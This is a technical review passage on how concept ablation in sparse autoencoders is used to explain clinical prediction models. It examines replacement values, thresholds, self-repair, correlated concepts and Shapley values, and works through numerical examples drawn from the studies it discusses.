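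With all latents in place, the fine-tuned model had an AUC of 0.979 for calcifications and 0.855 for masses. Keeping only about 10 highly active latents nearly restored the original AUC in several cases, while removing more than 10 caused it to drop sharply. So a small group of highly active latents can carry most of the information needed for a prediction.

This doesn't show that each latent in the group matters, because the AUC could depend on only two or three of them. The study also lacked a comparison with random groups of the same size, or with latents of similar activation from further down the list. Removing the most active latents changes the internal vector a lot, and that alone could cause some of the drop in AUC.

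Latent 15699 shows how an uninformative latent can reach the top of such a ranking. It responds to the background and is highly active whether or not an image has calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on an irrelevant feature, but high activation doesn't establish reliance. Mammo-CLIP's head is a single linear layer, so a latent that was equally active in every image would add the same amount to every logit. Removing it wouldn't change the order of the images, so the AUC would stay the same. Ablating latent 15699 alone and recording the change in each image's probability would test whether the model uses it.

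Ranking latents by the difference between the two averages would rank latents like this one lower, but it wouldn't solve the whole problem. In most of the comparisons by Guo and colleagues, groups chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than groups chosen by such differences.

### Training a network to choose

Yeo and colleagues leave the choice to a second network, called a selector. TI-SAE has 1,280 latents with four time windows each, so every patient has 5,120 latent-window combinations. The system first discards the half with the lowest activation energy, which is roughly the total activation within the window, adjusted for the window's length. The selector then scores the remaining 2,560 and picks 64.

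The selector's inputs describe the window's position and width, how active the latent is there, which variables it covers and how often staff measured them. They also include the patient vector and a score that multiplies activation by gradient, much like CAST's attribution. The selector can therefore learn when a strong activation matters. The initial filter still relies on activation, but it keeps half of the candidates, which is far less restrictive than keeping three latents out of 256.

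During training, the prediction model and the SAE stay fixed. The selector's loss has two parts:

- The logit computed from the selected concepts alone should match the original model's logit. The penalty is the squared difference.
- Without the selected concepts, the logit should move against the predicted outcome by at least 0.5. The penalty is the shortfall, multiplied by 0.1.

Suppose the original logit is 1.2 and the selected concepts alone give 1.0. The first penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. If the logit is 1.1 with all concepts and 0.9 without the selected ones, removing them lowers it by 0.2, which is 0.3 short of the target. The second penalty is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the total loss is 0.07.

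The loss applies to the selection as a whole, so the selector can learn to choose concepts that work well together. But its scores don't estimate how much the logit would change if one concept were removed. An explanation based on these scores still needs a separate ablation to measure each concept's effect.

Yeo and colleagues tested the ranking by removing concepts for 500 patients and measuring the absolute change in the predicted probability of death. Removing the 26 highest-scoring concepts changed the probability by 0.170 on average, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random from the selected concepts. The order within the selection is therefore informative, but removing the most active concepts first would have been a stricter test than removing them at random.

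Retraining only the selector leaves the selection fairly stable, with two runs sharing about 53 of their 64 top concepts for a typical patient. When the SAE is retrained as well and similar latents are matched across runs, one run's ranking recovers the other's top 64 much less well, scoring 0.40 out of 1, compared with 0.07 for random matches. The concepts a clinician sees for a given patient therefore depend partly on the training run.

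## What replaces a removed concept, and how the change in probability is read

Gradients can suggest which concepts to ablate, but the researcher still has to choose a value to replace the concept's activation, a way to pass the altered vector to the prediction head, and a scale for the change in the output. These choices affect the size of a concept's measured effect, and some can reverse its sign.

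### Zero, an average or another patient's value

ExtraCare replaces a concept's activation with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models that also uses zero ablation, cautions that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network component. This objection is weaker for SAE latents because only a few are active for any input, so most are usually zero.

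Setting a latent to zero can still convey information. If the latent represents kidney failure, a zero gives the prediction head what it would normally receive for a patient without kidney failure. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a value. Deletion removes the information that the original value conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one, or leave it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training. They argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

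Mean ablation replaces the concept's activation with the average over all patients instead of zero, and resample ablation replaces it with the activation from another patient drawn at random. A researcher can also construct a matched input, such as the same record without the codes for kidney failure, and use the activation from that input.

Concept 2 in the earlier example had an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6, and the patient's logit was 0.8. Suppose one in five of the other patients has an activation of 2.5 and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.5. Suppose also that the activation for the matched record is 0.2, because related codes keep the latent slightly active.

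| Replacement | New activation | New logit | New probability | Change (before − after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.4 | 0.401 | +0.289 |
| Average over patients | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.475 | +0.215 |
| Another patient, concept absent | 0 | −0.4 | 0.401 | +0.289 |
| Another patient, concept present | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.750 | −0.060 |
| Matched record | 0.2 | −0.28 | 0.430 | +0.260 |

Replacing the concept's value with zero shows what the model would predict if the concept were absent. Replacing it with the average shows what the model would predict if the patient had a typical amount of the concept, which is closer to not knowing whether she has it. A single value drawn from another patient is unreliable on its own, because one draw in five here gives a change of the opposite sign. Over many draws, the average change in probability is 0.219, which measures how much the prediction depends on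 this patient having her own value instead of someone else's. Using the value from the matched record shows how much of the effect of one specific edit to the record passes through this concept.

Replacing an activation with zero can also move the logit in the opposite direction from replacing it with the average. If a patient's activation is 0.3, replacing it with zero lowers the logit by 0.18, while replacing it with the average, 0.5, raises it by 0.12. Both results are correct, because she has more of the concept than a patient without it but less than the average patient. A chart of concept effects should therefore include the replacement value.

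Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the removed part with the constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible to the original ones, on average over a task. They prove that no other replacement that ignores the input increases the loss by less, so they attribute any additional loss from such a replacement to spoofing. They tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They removed attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. For the median component, the increase in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation.

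Most of what zero ablation measured in that test was therefore spoofing. Zero ablation may well cause less spoofing with SAE latents, since zero is a more natural value for them than for an attention head. For a linear head and squared error on the logit, the optimal constant is the mean, because the average of (w(a − s_k))² over patients is smallest when a equals the average of s_k. Mean ablation would thus be an easy way to find what the head in ExtraCare predicts without the concept's value.

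### Matched inputs in medical imaging

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use matched inputs to study medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one failure they examine, a chest X-ray clearly shows pneumonia, but the accompanying text says the patient reported no cough, and the model gives the wrong answer. For each such case, they make a clean version with the same image and question but without the conflicting text. They then run the model on the conflicting version and replace one layer's output with that layer's output from the clean version.

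They score the answers with a margin, δ = log p(wrong answer) − log p(right answer), and calculate how much of the shift the replacement undoes:

S = |δ_conflict − δ_clean| − |δ_patched − δ_clean|

If the margin is −2 for the clean input, +1 for the conflicting one and −1 after the replacement, the shift from the clean margin falls from 3 to 1. Then S = 3 − 1 = 2, so the replacement undoes two thirds of the shift. In one model, Hulu-Med 4B, the score peaked across layers 12 to 17.

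The comparison is informative because the two inputs differ in one known respect. However, Zhu and colleagues find individual attention heads within those layers by scaling each head's output almost to zero, which is close to zero ablation. They don't use an SAE, and their results concern layers and attention heads, not named clinical concepts.

Matching is harder for health records. Deleting the code for acute kidney failure from the 71-year-old's record would leave any codes for dialysis or complications of the failure. Li and Janson note that constructing matched inputs takes human judgment and must be redone for each task. The replacement also depends on the original input, so it can retain some of the information it is supposed to remove.

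### Combinations that no patient produces

A normal value for one latent can still create an abnormal combination with the others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for swaps of single coordinates. Suppose a network's internal states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the disc. With enough swaps, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the axes, in which every value of one coordinate can occur with every value of the other. Clinical concepts don't combine that freely. For example, zeroing a kidney failure latent while a dialysis latent stays active creates a combination that probably never occurred in the model's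 training data.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered states in language models for three common methods, including replacing a layer's vectors with their SAE reconstructions. In each case, the altered states differed from the natural ones by more than natural variation would explain. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The difference is harmless if it has no effect on the rest of the network, but they call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs, because the output then changes through a mechanism that played no part in the original prediction.

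Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention produced an unusual state. The obvious check, measuring how far the altered state was from the nearest natural ones, didn't work. On a pronoun-choice task, it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying interventions that had succeeded through a planted pathway, where 0.5 is guessing.

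A better check was to confine every later neuron to its range on ordinary inputs with the same output, and measure how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This check scored 0.82 or higher for every model when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one kind of intervention. Liu and Chen had optimized this kind to switch a verb between singular and plural without using the directions that normally carry this information. None of these interventions zeroes an SAE latent, so the rates for concept ablation could be quite different.

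The risk depends on how much of the network comes after the SAE. ExtraCare has only one linear layer there, so it has no hidden pathway to activate, and an odd combination of concepts is mainly a problem for the clinical interpretation. In CAST, transformer layers follow the SAE, with more of them when it is at layer 8 than at layer 11, so the check by Liu and Chen would be worth running.

### Subtracting a concept from the original vector

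The simplest way to pass an ablation on to the rest of the model is to decode the altered list of activations and use the result in place of the original vector. This adds the reconstruction error to the concept's effect. The toy patient with high blood pressure and anxiety has the vector (0.87, 0.5), and the logit for one diagnosis is twice the second number, so her logit is 1.0. Decoding her unaltered list gives (0.43, 0.25) and a logit of 0.5, so reconstruction alone lowers the logit by 0.5. Setting the anxiety latent to zero before decoding gives (0, 0.5) and a logit of 1.0, so removing anxiety raises the logit by 0.5. The two changes cancel out, and anxiety seems to have no effect when the ablated logit is compared with the original.

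CAST avoids this in the same way as Bricken and colleagues did, by subtracting from the original vector only what the unwanted latents contribute:

h̃_t = h_t − Σ_{j∈T̄} z_{t,j} d_j

Here h_t is the vector for token t at the SAE's layer, and z_{t,j} and d_j are again latent j's activation and decoder direction. The sum runs over T̄, the set of latents that a language model classified as either irrelevant to the task or artifacts of documentation, such as note templates. Mu and Chen apply this formula during fine-tuning to stop the model from using those latents. To measure the effect of a clinical concept, they start from h̃, the state that the deployed model uses, and also subtract that concept's contribution.

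For the toy patient, subtracting 0.5 × (0.87, −0.5) from the original vector changes its second number to 0.75. This raises the logit from 1.0 to 1.5, which is the effect of removing the anxiety latent alone.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of vision models, uses an equivalent formula. It decodes the list before and after the change, subtracts the first result from the second, and adds the difference to the original vector, so the reconstruction error and the decoder's bias cancel. The same approach works for any replacement value. Guo and colleagues write zero ablation as adding −z d to the original vector and mean ablation as adding (r − z) d, where r is the reference value.

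A drawback of subtraction is that it can understate a concept's effect, because any part of the concept that the SAE misses stays in the vector. A toy patient with high blood pressure alone has a second number of 1 and a logit of 2.0, but the subtraction only reached 1.5 because the SAE had captured anxiety at half its strength. Mu and Chen point out that clinical information the SAE fails to reconstruct passes through CAST unchanged.

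### Which path ExtraCare explains

ExtraCare's ablation formula takes the 256 activations as input, while the deployed head takes the patient vector v. Hu and colleagues may decode the activations first, as they effectively do in another appendix when they run the deployed head on a rescaled reconstruction. But a separate classifier trained on the activations would also fit the formula, and the published description doesn't rule that out, though the accompanying code might.

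If the study used a separate classifier, the ablations explain that classifier. A latent could strongly affect its output but barely affect the output of the head that produced the probability the clinician sees. An explanation of a prediction has to use the computation that produced it, or at least come with evidence that the classifier and the head agree.

If Hu and colleagues decode first, the explanation describes the right head but starts from the wrong vector. Their other appendix gives an idea of how much this matters by testing whether the remainder z affects predictions. They replace v with the rescaled reconstruction, αv̂, and keep the head fixed. The share of a patient's diagnoses among the model's top five predictions falls from 79.9% to 66.3% in mental health facilities and from 77.1% to 68.4% in school-based health centers.

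Hu and colleagues conclude that the head uses facility-specific information in z. But z is also the reconstruction error that remains after rescaling, so the same figures show that the head predicts noticeably worse from a reconstruction than from v. In the mental health facilities, the predicted probability falls from 0.251 to 0.159 for generalized anxiety disorder and from 0.274 to 0.208 for unspecified anxiety disorder. Both changes exceed the 0.05 threshold before any concept is removed.

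The ablation formula computes both probabilities from the activations, so this shift does not affect the measured effect of each latent. But the probability before ablation could be closer to 0.159 than to the deployed model's 0.251. Using CAST's subtraction in ExtraCare would fix this with almost no extra computation.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The effect of a given change in the logit depends on the starting probability, p. For small changes, the probability moves by about p(1 − p) times the change in the logit. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.50 and about 0.02 when p is 0.02. The table shows the effect of removing a concept that contributes 0.5 to the logit.

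| Probability before | Probability after | Absolute fall | Relative fall | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 39% | 39% |
| 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.037 | 37% | 39% |
| 0.50 | 0.378 | 0.122 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.90 | 0.845 | 0.055 | 6% | 39% |

With a linear head, the logit change depends only on the concept's activation and weight, and the odds fall by the same proportion in every row. The logit is therefore the natural scale for comparing a concept's effect on the prediction across patients or diagnoses. The absolute change in probability also depends on everything else in the patient's record.

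The change in probability can also depend on how the researchers trained the model. Deaths are rare in Mu and Chen's data, so their loss gives each death about 26 times the weight of a survival. With an ordinary weighted loss, this would add about 3.27 to the logit, and a patient with the average risk of 3.7% would get a predicted probability of 50%. Mu and Chen use a variant called focal loss, which distorts the probabilities in a less regular way. Removing a concept worth 0.18 in log-odds, the average for their palliative care latent, would lower the patient's predicted probability by 0.6 percentage points if it started at 3.7%, but by 4.5 points if it started at 50%. The logit would change by 0.18 in both cases.

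Relative changes work well for rare events, but they depend on which outcome the researcher counts. If the predicted probability of death falls from 98% to 97%, the relative decrease is about 1%, but the probability of survival rises from 2% to 3%, a relative increase of 50%. On the logit scale, the two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Doctors deciding on treatment still need probabilities, because they want to know how many patients in a hundred are likely to have the event. For the 71-year-old, the fall from 12% to 8% is 4 percentage points, a third of her predicted risk, or 0.45 on the logit scale. Reporting the probabilities before and after the ablation, in that order, lets the reader see the direction of the change and calculate all three measures of its size. ExtraCare's rule would discard this result because a change of 0.04 is below its threshold.

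### The threshold of 0.05

A fixed threshold for the change in probability, such as 0.05, requires a different contribution to the logit for each diagnosis. Removing a concept lowers a probability of 0.50 by 0.05 only if the concept contributed at least 0.20 to the logit. For a probability of 0.06, the contribution has to be at least 1.84, about nine times as much. If the probability is below 0.05, removing a concept that supports the diagnosis can't lower it by 0.05, however important the concept is to the prediction.

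Concepts that count against a rare diagnosis can still pass, because removing them raises the probability. Suppose a diagnosis has a predicted probability of 0.03, and one concept adds 1.2 to the logit while another subtracts 1.2. Removing the supporting concept lowers the probability to 0.009, a change of 0.021. Removing the opposing concept raises it to 0.093, a change of 0.063. Only the opposing concept passes. Since ExtraCare drops the sign of the change, a reader would probably mistake that concept for the model's main reason to expect the diagnosis.

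Hu and colleagues tested how much the exact threshold matters by varying it from 0.04 to 0.07 and sorting the codes into the four groups again each time. They kept the patients, latents, candidate codes and domain rankings fixed. They then computed a calibration error, which measures how far the groups lie from their ideal positions.

| Threshold | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 |
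| 0.06 | 0.40 |
| 0.07 | 0.61 |

Hu and colleagues describe the groups as stable at thresholds around 0.05 to 0.06. This is generous, because raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.06 increases the error by a quarter, and lowering it to 0.04 increases it by more than three quarters. In their main comparison, an ordinary SAE had an error of 0.37. ExtraCare's error is lower than that at a threshold of 0.05 but higher at the other three thresholds. They didn't vary the threshold for the ordinary SAE, which might do better at a different setting.

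The group averages behind these errors are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. Changing the threshold for label impact moves codes between the high-impact and low-impact groups, but not across the domain split. The codes with low domain sensitivity should therefore be the same set at every threshold, with the same average facility specificity. But the two groups that make up this set average 0.44 and 0.40 at a threshold of 0.04, and 0.23 and 0.18 at 0.05. Moving codes between the groups can't lower both averages this far. Either Hu and colleagues averaged the codes in a way they don't describe, or something besides the threshold changed. Until they clarify this, the sweep is weak evidence for any particular threshold and gives little reason to think the choice between 0.04 and 0.05 is unimportant.

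## What goes wrong when concepts are correlated

A single ablation changes one activation and leaves the patient's other concepts in place. If another concept carries the same information, or if the model responds to two concepts only in combination, the probability change can be a very poor measure of how much the prediction depends on the ablated concept. Choosing a better replacement value doesn't solve this, because the other concepts are still present.

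### When either concept is enough, and when the model needs both

Suppose a model computes a logit of −3 for death within 30 days and adds 4 if a kidney failure concept, a dialysis concept, or both are present. A patient with both has a logit of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.731. Removing either concept alone changes nothing, because the other is still present. Removing both lowers the logit to −3 and the probability to 0.047. A chart of single ablations would therefore show no effect for either concept, even though they are the only two that raised the predicted probability.

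A second model adds the 4 only if both concepts are present. The same patient again has a probability of 0.731, but now removing either concept lowers it to 0.047.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change after removing kidney failure | 0 | 0.684 |
| Change after removing dialysis | 0 | 0.684 |
| Sum of the two changes | 0 | 1.368 |
| Change after removing both | 0.684 | 0.684 |

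In the second model, the two attributions add up to twice the total effect, and their sum is greater than 1, the most any probability can fall. Each single ablation still correctly describes the model, since the first model would predict 0.731 without the kidney failure concept. But it is a mistake to read the attributions as each concept's share of the prediction.

ExtraCare's linear head can't produce either pattern on the logit scale, where contributions add up, but milder versions appear on the probability scale. If the constant is −1 and two concepts each add 3, the probability is 0.993. Removing one concept lowers it by 0.11 and removing both lowers it by 0.72, so the two single drops add up to less than a third of the joint drop. If the constant is −6 and two concepts each add 2, the probability is 0.119. Removing one concept lowers it by 0.101 and removing both lowers it by 0.117,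 so the two single drops add up to 0.202, far more than the joint drop. Rare outcomes such as death within 30 days will tend to show this second pattern.

CAST has transformer layers after its SAE, so it could contain the strong versions too. Its gradient estimates wouldn't reveal the redundant pair, because when removing a concept leaves a logit unchanged, the logit's slope is usually near zero too. Mu and Chen checked each estimate against the effect of removing the same latent alone, so the close agreement they found is no evidence about pairs.

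### Weights that the data leave open

Correlation also causes trouble in a purely linear model. Suppose two concepts always occur together, each with an activation of 1, and the constant is −1.2. Three models give the concepts different weights:

| Weights | Probability with both | Change without concept 1 | Change without concept 2 | Change without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0 | 0.5 | +0.269 | 0 | +0.269 |
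| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.146 | +0.146 | +0.269 |
| 2.4 and −1.2 | 0.5 | +0.417 | −0.269 | +0.269 |

All three models predict 0.5 for patients with both concepts and 0.231 for patients with neither, so no accuracy test on such patients can tell the models apart. Yet concept 2 is irrelevant in the first model, supports the prediction in the second and opposes it in the third. Ablation correctly recovers each model's weights. But those weights depend on how training happened to turn out, so a clinician would be wrong to read a medical meaning into them.

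Training methods often break the tie by penalizing large weights. A penalty on the squared weights favors the second model (0.72, against 1.44 and 7.20), while a penalty on their absolute sizes leaves the first two tied at 1.2. Penalties make the attributions more stable, but the choice of model then comes from the penalty rather than from evidence about the patients. In real data, two concepts rarely coincide perfectly. If 9,950 of 10,000 patients with either concept have both, the split between the weights depends on the other 50, some of whom may have incomplete records.

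Yeo and colleagues trained TI-SAE on five networks that predict death from the same intensive-care data, then matched the latents of one network with those of the other four. The matched latents involved similar variables, with 78% to 88% of pairs sharing at least two of their top three. The rankings of which latents mattered were much less similar. One network's ranking recovered another's top concepts with a score between 0.09 and 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.06 for random matching and 0.40 when TI-SAE was retrained on the same network. Some of the disagreement must come from imperfect matching and real differences between the networks, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the weights are undetermined.

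### Why clinical concepts come in groups

Some diseases, such as diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, occur together because one leads to another or because they share a cause. Tests are also grouped together. A basic metabolic panel measures creatinine, urea nitrogen, potassium and several other substances in one blood sample, so a network given one of these values is nearly always given the rest. In TI-SAE, a latent labelled acute kidney injury combines rising creatinine, rising urea nitrogen and falling urine output, and each of the three is partly a proxy for the others.

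Coding rules also create overlap. In the US version of ICD-10, a patient with type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease gets the code E11.22, and the coder is supposed to add a second code from N18 for the stage of the kidney disease. One illness therefore produces two entries that nearly always appear together. Less formal habits have a similar effect. For example, one clinic may record generalized anxiety as F41.1, while another records the same complaint as F41.9, which doesn't specify the type of anxiety.

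A single latent can also combine correlated variables. One TI-SAE latent represents severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, through low carbon dioxide and a negative base excess. Its third variable is a type of insulin. Yeo and colleagues suggest that insulin may appear there because these variables occur together in diabetic patients, not because of a direct physiological link.

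### Networks that compensate for a missing part

In a deep network, later layers can compensate for part of an ablation's effect, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described it in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They compared two measures of each layer's importance, its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted word and the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

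For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the leading word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The drop should have been at least that large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more, and late layers that normally suppress the leading word suppressed it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and could have taught it to keep backup components.

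Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied the effect of removing individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct word but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from word to word, and sometimes the logit rose after the removal.

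Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalization, a routine step that divides the network's internal vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the divisor falls and the remaining contributions to the logit grow. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it lowers the divisor by about 2%, the remaining contributions grow by about 0.3, which offsets more than half of the loss. This happens even if no other component compensates for the missing head. Nearly every transformer contains such a step, so normalization alone could cause the effects of single latents in a model like CAST to be understated.

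Recent papers give different accounts of the rest of the mechanism. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain it by backups that stay dormant until something fails. They tested GPT-2 on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store", where three attention heads play a large part in supplying the right name. The logit for the right name exceeds that for the wrong one by 2.57, and removing the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads as well caused damage 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

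Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. In their account, some components oppose a signal all the time, and removing the signal releases the opposition. They varied the strength of a signal in small steps while four language models judged statements as true or false. A component's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

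Here λ is 1 when the signal has its normal strength, 0 when it carries no information and −1 when it points to the opposite answer. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. If "own" is 0.2 and γ is −0.8, the component opposes the correct verdict by 0.6 in the intact model, opposes it by 0.2 at half strength and supports it by 0.2 once the signal is gone. A dormant backup would stay at its resting value until the signal fell below some level. An ordinary ablation tests only one strength, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup.

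Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence that standing opposition is common. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components that write words for truth or falsity, and the straight line failed for signals pushed beyond the opposite answer. In the circuit that Gong and colleagues studied, seven of the ten heads that the signal could reach followed the line.

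*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) offers some support for both accounts. As the first ten heads that retrieve earlier text are removed one at a time from a small language model, the net response of the backup heads grows and the heads that suppress copying gradually stop suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads doesn't reproduce the backup response, so the response must depend on more than the loss of that input.

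When an ablation has a small effect because of a counterweight, the attribution reflects the signal's true net effect, since the intact prediction already includes some opposition. But if the effect is small because a dormant backup took over after the ablation, the attribution hides the intact prediction's dependence on the removed part.

Opposition between layers may also affect which latents an SAE finds. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they removed the previous layer's addition, the next layer often added something similar, especially early in the network, although they caution that such an extreme change may trigger unrelated repair. They suggest, but haven't tested, that each layer adds several candidate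 ideas and the next layer deletes the wrong ones. If so, an SAE at a single layer would find some latents that are active but have little effect because the next layer deletes them.

None of these six studies removes SAE latents from a clinical model. ExtraCare has a single linear layer after its latents, so it can't compensate for a removed latent. CAST can compensate, and researchers would need to measure by how much.

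### Concepts that a model can infer from the rest

A related weakness of deleting a concept from the text is that the model may infer it from what remains. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether the explanations that language models write match what actually influences their answers. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and edit the question so that one of them could no longer be determined. They then collected 50 answers to each version from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the change in the distribution of answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and has no upper limit.

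One of the 30 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, describes a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, and is "noted to be anorexic". She insists that she is fat and refuses further fluids and hospital meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Every explanation from all three models mentioned her eating disorder, yet deleting it changed their answers by only 0.01 to 0.04. Deleting the mention of a cold apartment from another question changed Claude's answers by 1.32.

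A reader who never saw the word "anorexic" would still suspect an eating disorder from the patient's refusal of meals and the comment about her weight, and Matton and colleagues think the models may have done the same. The small effect of deleting the word is therefore equally compatible with models that ignore the diagnosis and models that depend on it heavily, so it doesn't establish that the models' explanations are false, even though they look false at face value. Deleting the comment about her weight has the same problem, because her refusal of food hints at what was deleted.

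Replacing a concept's value is less vulnerable to this problem than deleting the concept, because the model can use the stated value instead of inferring one. Matton and colleagues did this in a separate test of social bias, where they swapped details such as which of two people was rich. For the medical questions, they used only deletion because it is hard to judge what a changed clinical value implies. For future work, they propose editing several correlated concepts at once.

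Some of the concepts GPT-4o listed weren't separate. For a man with a heart attack, it listed his symptoms and his reason for coming to hospital as two concepts with the same content, so deleting one meant deleting the other. Two of the 15 medical questions checked had such a pair.

Concept ablation avoids part of this difficulty. If the layers before the SAE have already inferred anorexia, and one latent represents it, zeroing that latent removes the inference regardless of which inputs produced it. Layers after the SAE could still infer anorexia again from the other latents. ExtraCare has no later layers, but the other latents can still contribute directly to the same diagnosis.

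### Removing concepts together

The obvious remedy is joint ablation, which removes both concepts together. The interaction is the effect of joint ablation minus the sum of the single effects. It is 0.684 − 0 = +0.684 for the model in which either concept is enough, and 0.684 − 1.368 = −0.684 for the model that needs both. A positive interaction therefore suggests redundancy and a negative one suggests joint need, at least on a scale where independent contributions would add up. Joint ablation also works when the weights are undetermined, because removing the pair gives +0.269 in all three models. It also represents a more ordinary patient, since having neither kidney failure nor dialysis is more usual than being on dialysis with working kidneys.

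The drawback of removing latents in pairs is the number of combinations. ExtraCare's three ablated latents form only three pairs, but its 256 latents form 32,640, and CAST's 8,192 form more than 33 million. Removing a pair can still leave a third concept that carries the same information.

Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a group of components that the researcher already considers important. They measure the effect of removing each remaining component twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and rank the components by how much the effect grows when the group is absent. This takes two runs per component plus two shared ones, and it captures interactions of every order between a component and the group without listing them. For the eight backup heads in GPT-2, this ranking had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ranking by single ablation, which is only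 a little better than guessing. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a component that does nothing, so no score based on those three numbers could tell them apart.

The result depends heavily on the starting group. With other groups of three heads that caused similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. In a clinical model, the starting group could be all latents with kidney-related names, but then any naming error would affect the result. Grouping latents by correlated activations avoids relying on names but requires an arbitrary cutoff. Both methods produce a single number for the group, which the researcher cannot divide among its members.

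### Shapley values and the problem of absent concepts

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the concepts. The method removes the concepts one after another in every possible order, records the change each removal causes, and averages these changes for each concept. For the redundant pair, removing the first concept causes no change and removing the second causes a change of 0.684. Each concept is first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.342, and the two values add up to the total effect.

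When the model needs both concepts, removing either one causes the whole change and then removing the other causes no further change, so each concept again gets 0.342. Shapley values therefore add up to the total change, but they don't distinguish a model that needs only one of the two concepts from a model that needs both. They also don't resolve undetermined weights, because for a linear model with zero as the replacement, a concept's Shapley value on the logit scale is its weight times its activation.

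The method also takes a lot of computation. Sixty-four concepts have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible subsets, so researchers sample orders in which to remove the concepts. A sample of 100 orders would take about 6,400 runs per patient.

Shapley values are often calculated with values drawn from other patients in place of zero, which raises the question of how to draw them. One option is to draw a removed concept's value independently of everything else about the patient. The other is to draw it conditionally, from patients who share the concepts still in place. Take the three linear models again, and suppose half of all patients have both concepts and half have neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values on the logit scale are:

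| Weights | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 0 | 0.6 and 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| 2.4 and −1.2 | 1.2 and −0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 |

With conditional draws, keeping either concept implies that the patient also has the other, so the expected prediction changes only when both are removed. The three models then get identical attributions, which removes the arbitrariness. But in the first model, concept 2 gets half the credit even though the model multiplies it by zero.

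Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, regard it as a mistake to draw absent features conditional on the features that remain. They argue that removing a feature is an intervention on one of the model's inputs and leaves the others unchanged, so absent features should be drawn independently of the rest. The model then has to process combinations that never occur, such as dialysis in a patient with healthy kidneys, and its output for them may be meaningless. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to both methods and doubt that Shapley values provide what people want from explanations.

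If the claim is about the model, Janzing and his co-authors have the better argument, because a concept with zero weight has no effect on the model's output. Conditional draws are suited to measuring how much we can learn about the prediction from a concept. Ordinary concept ablation is closer to independent draws, since it sets one latent to zero regardless of the others.

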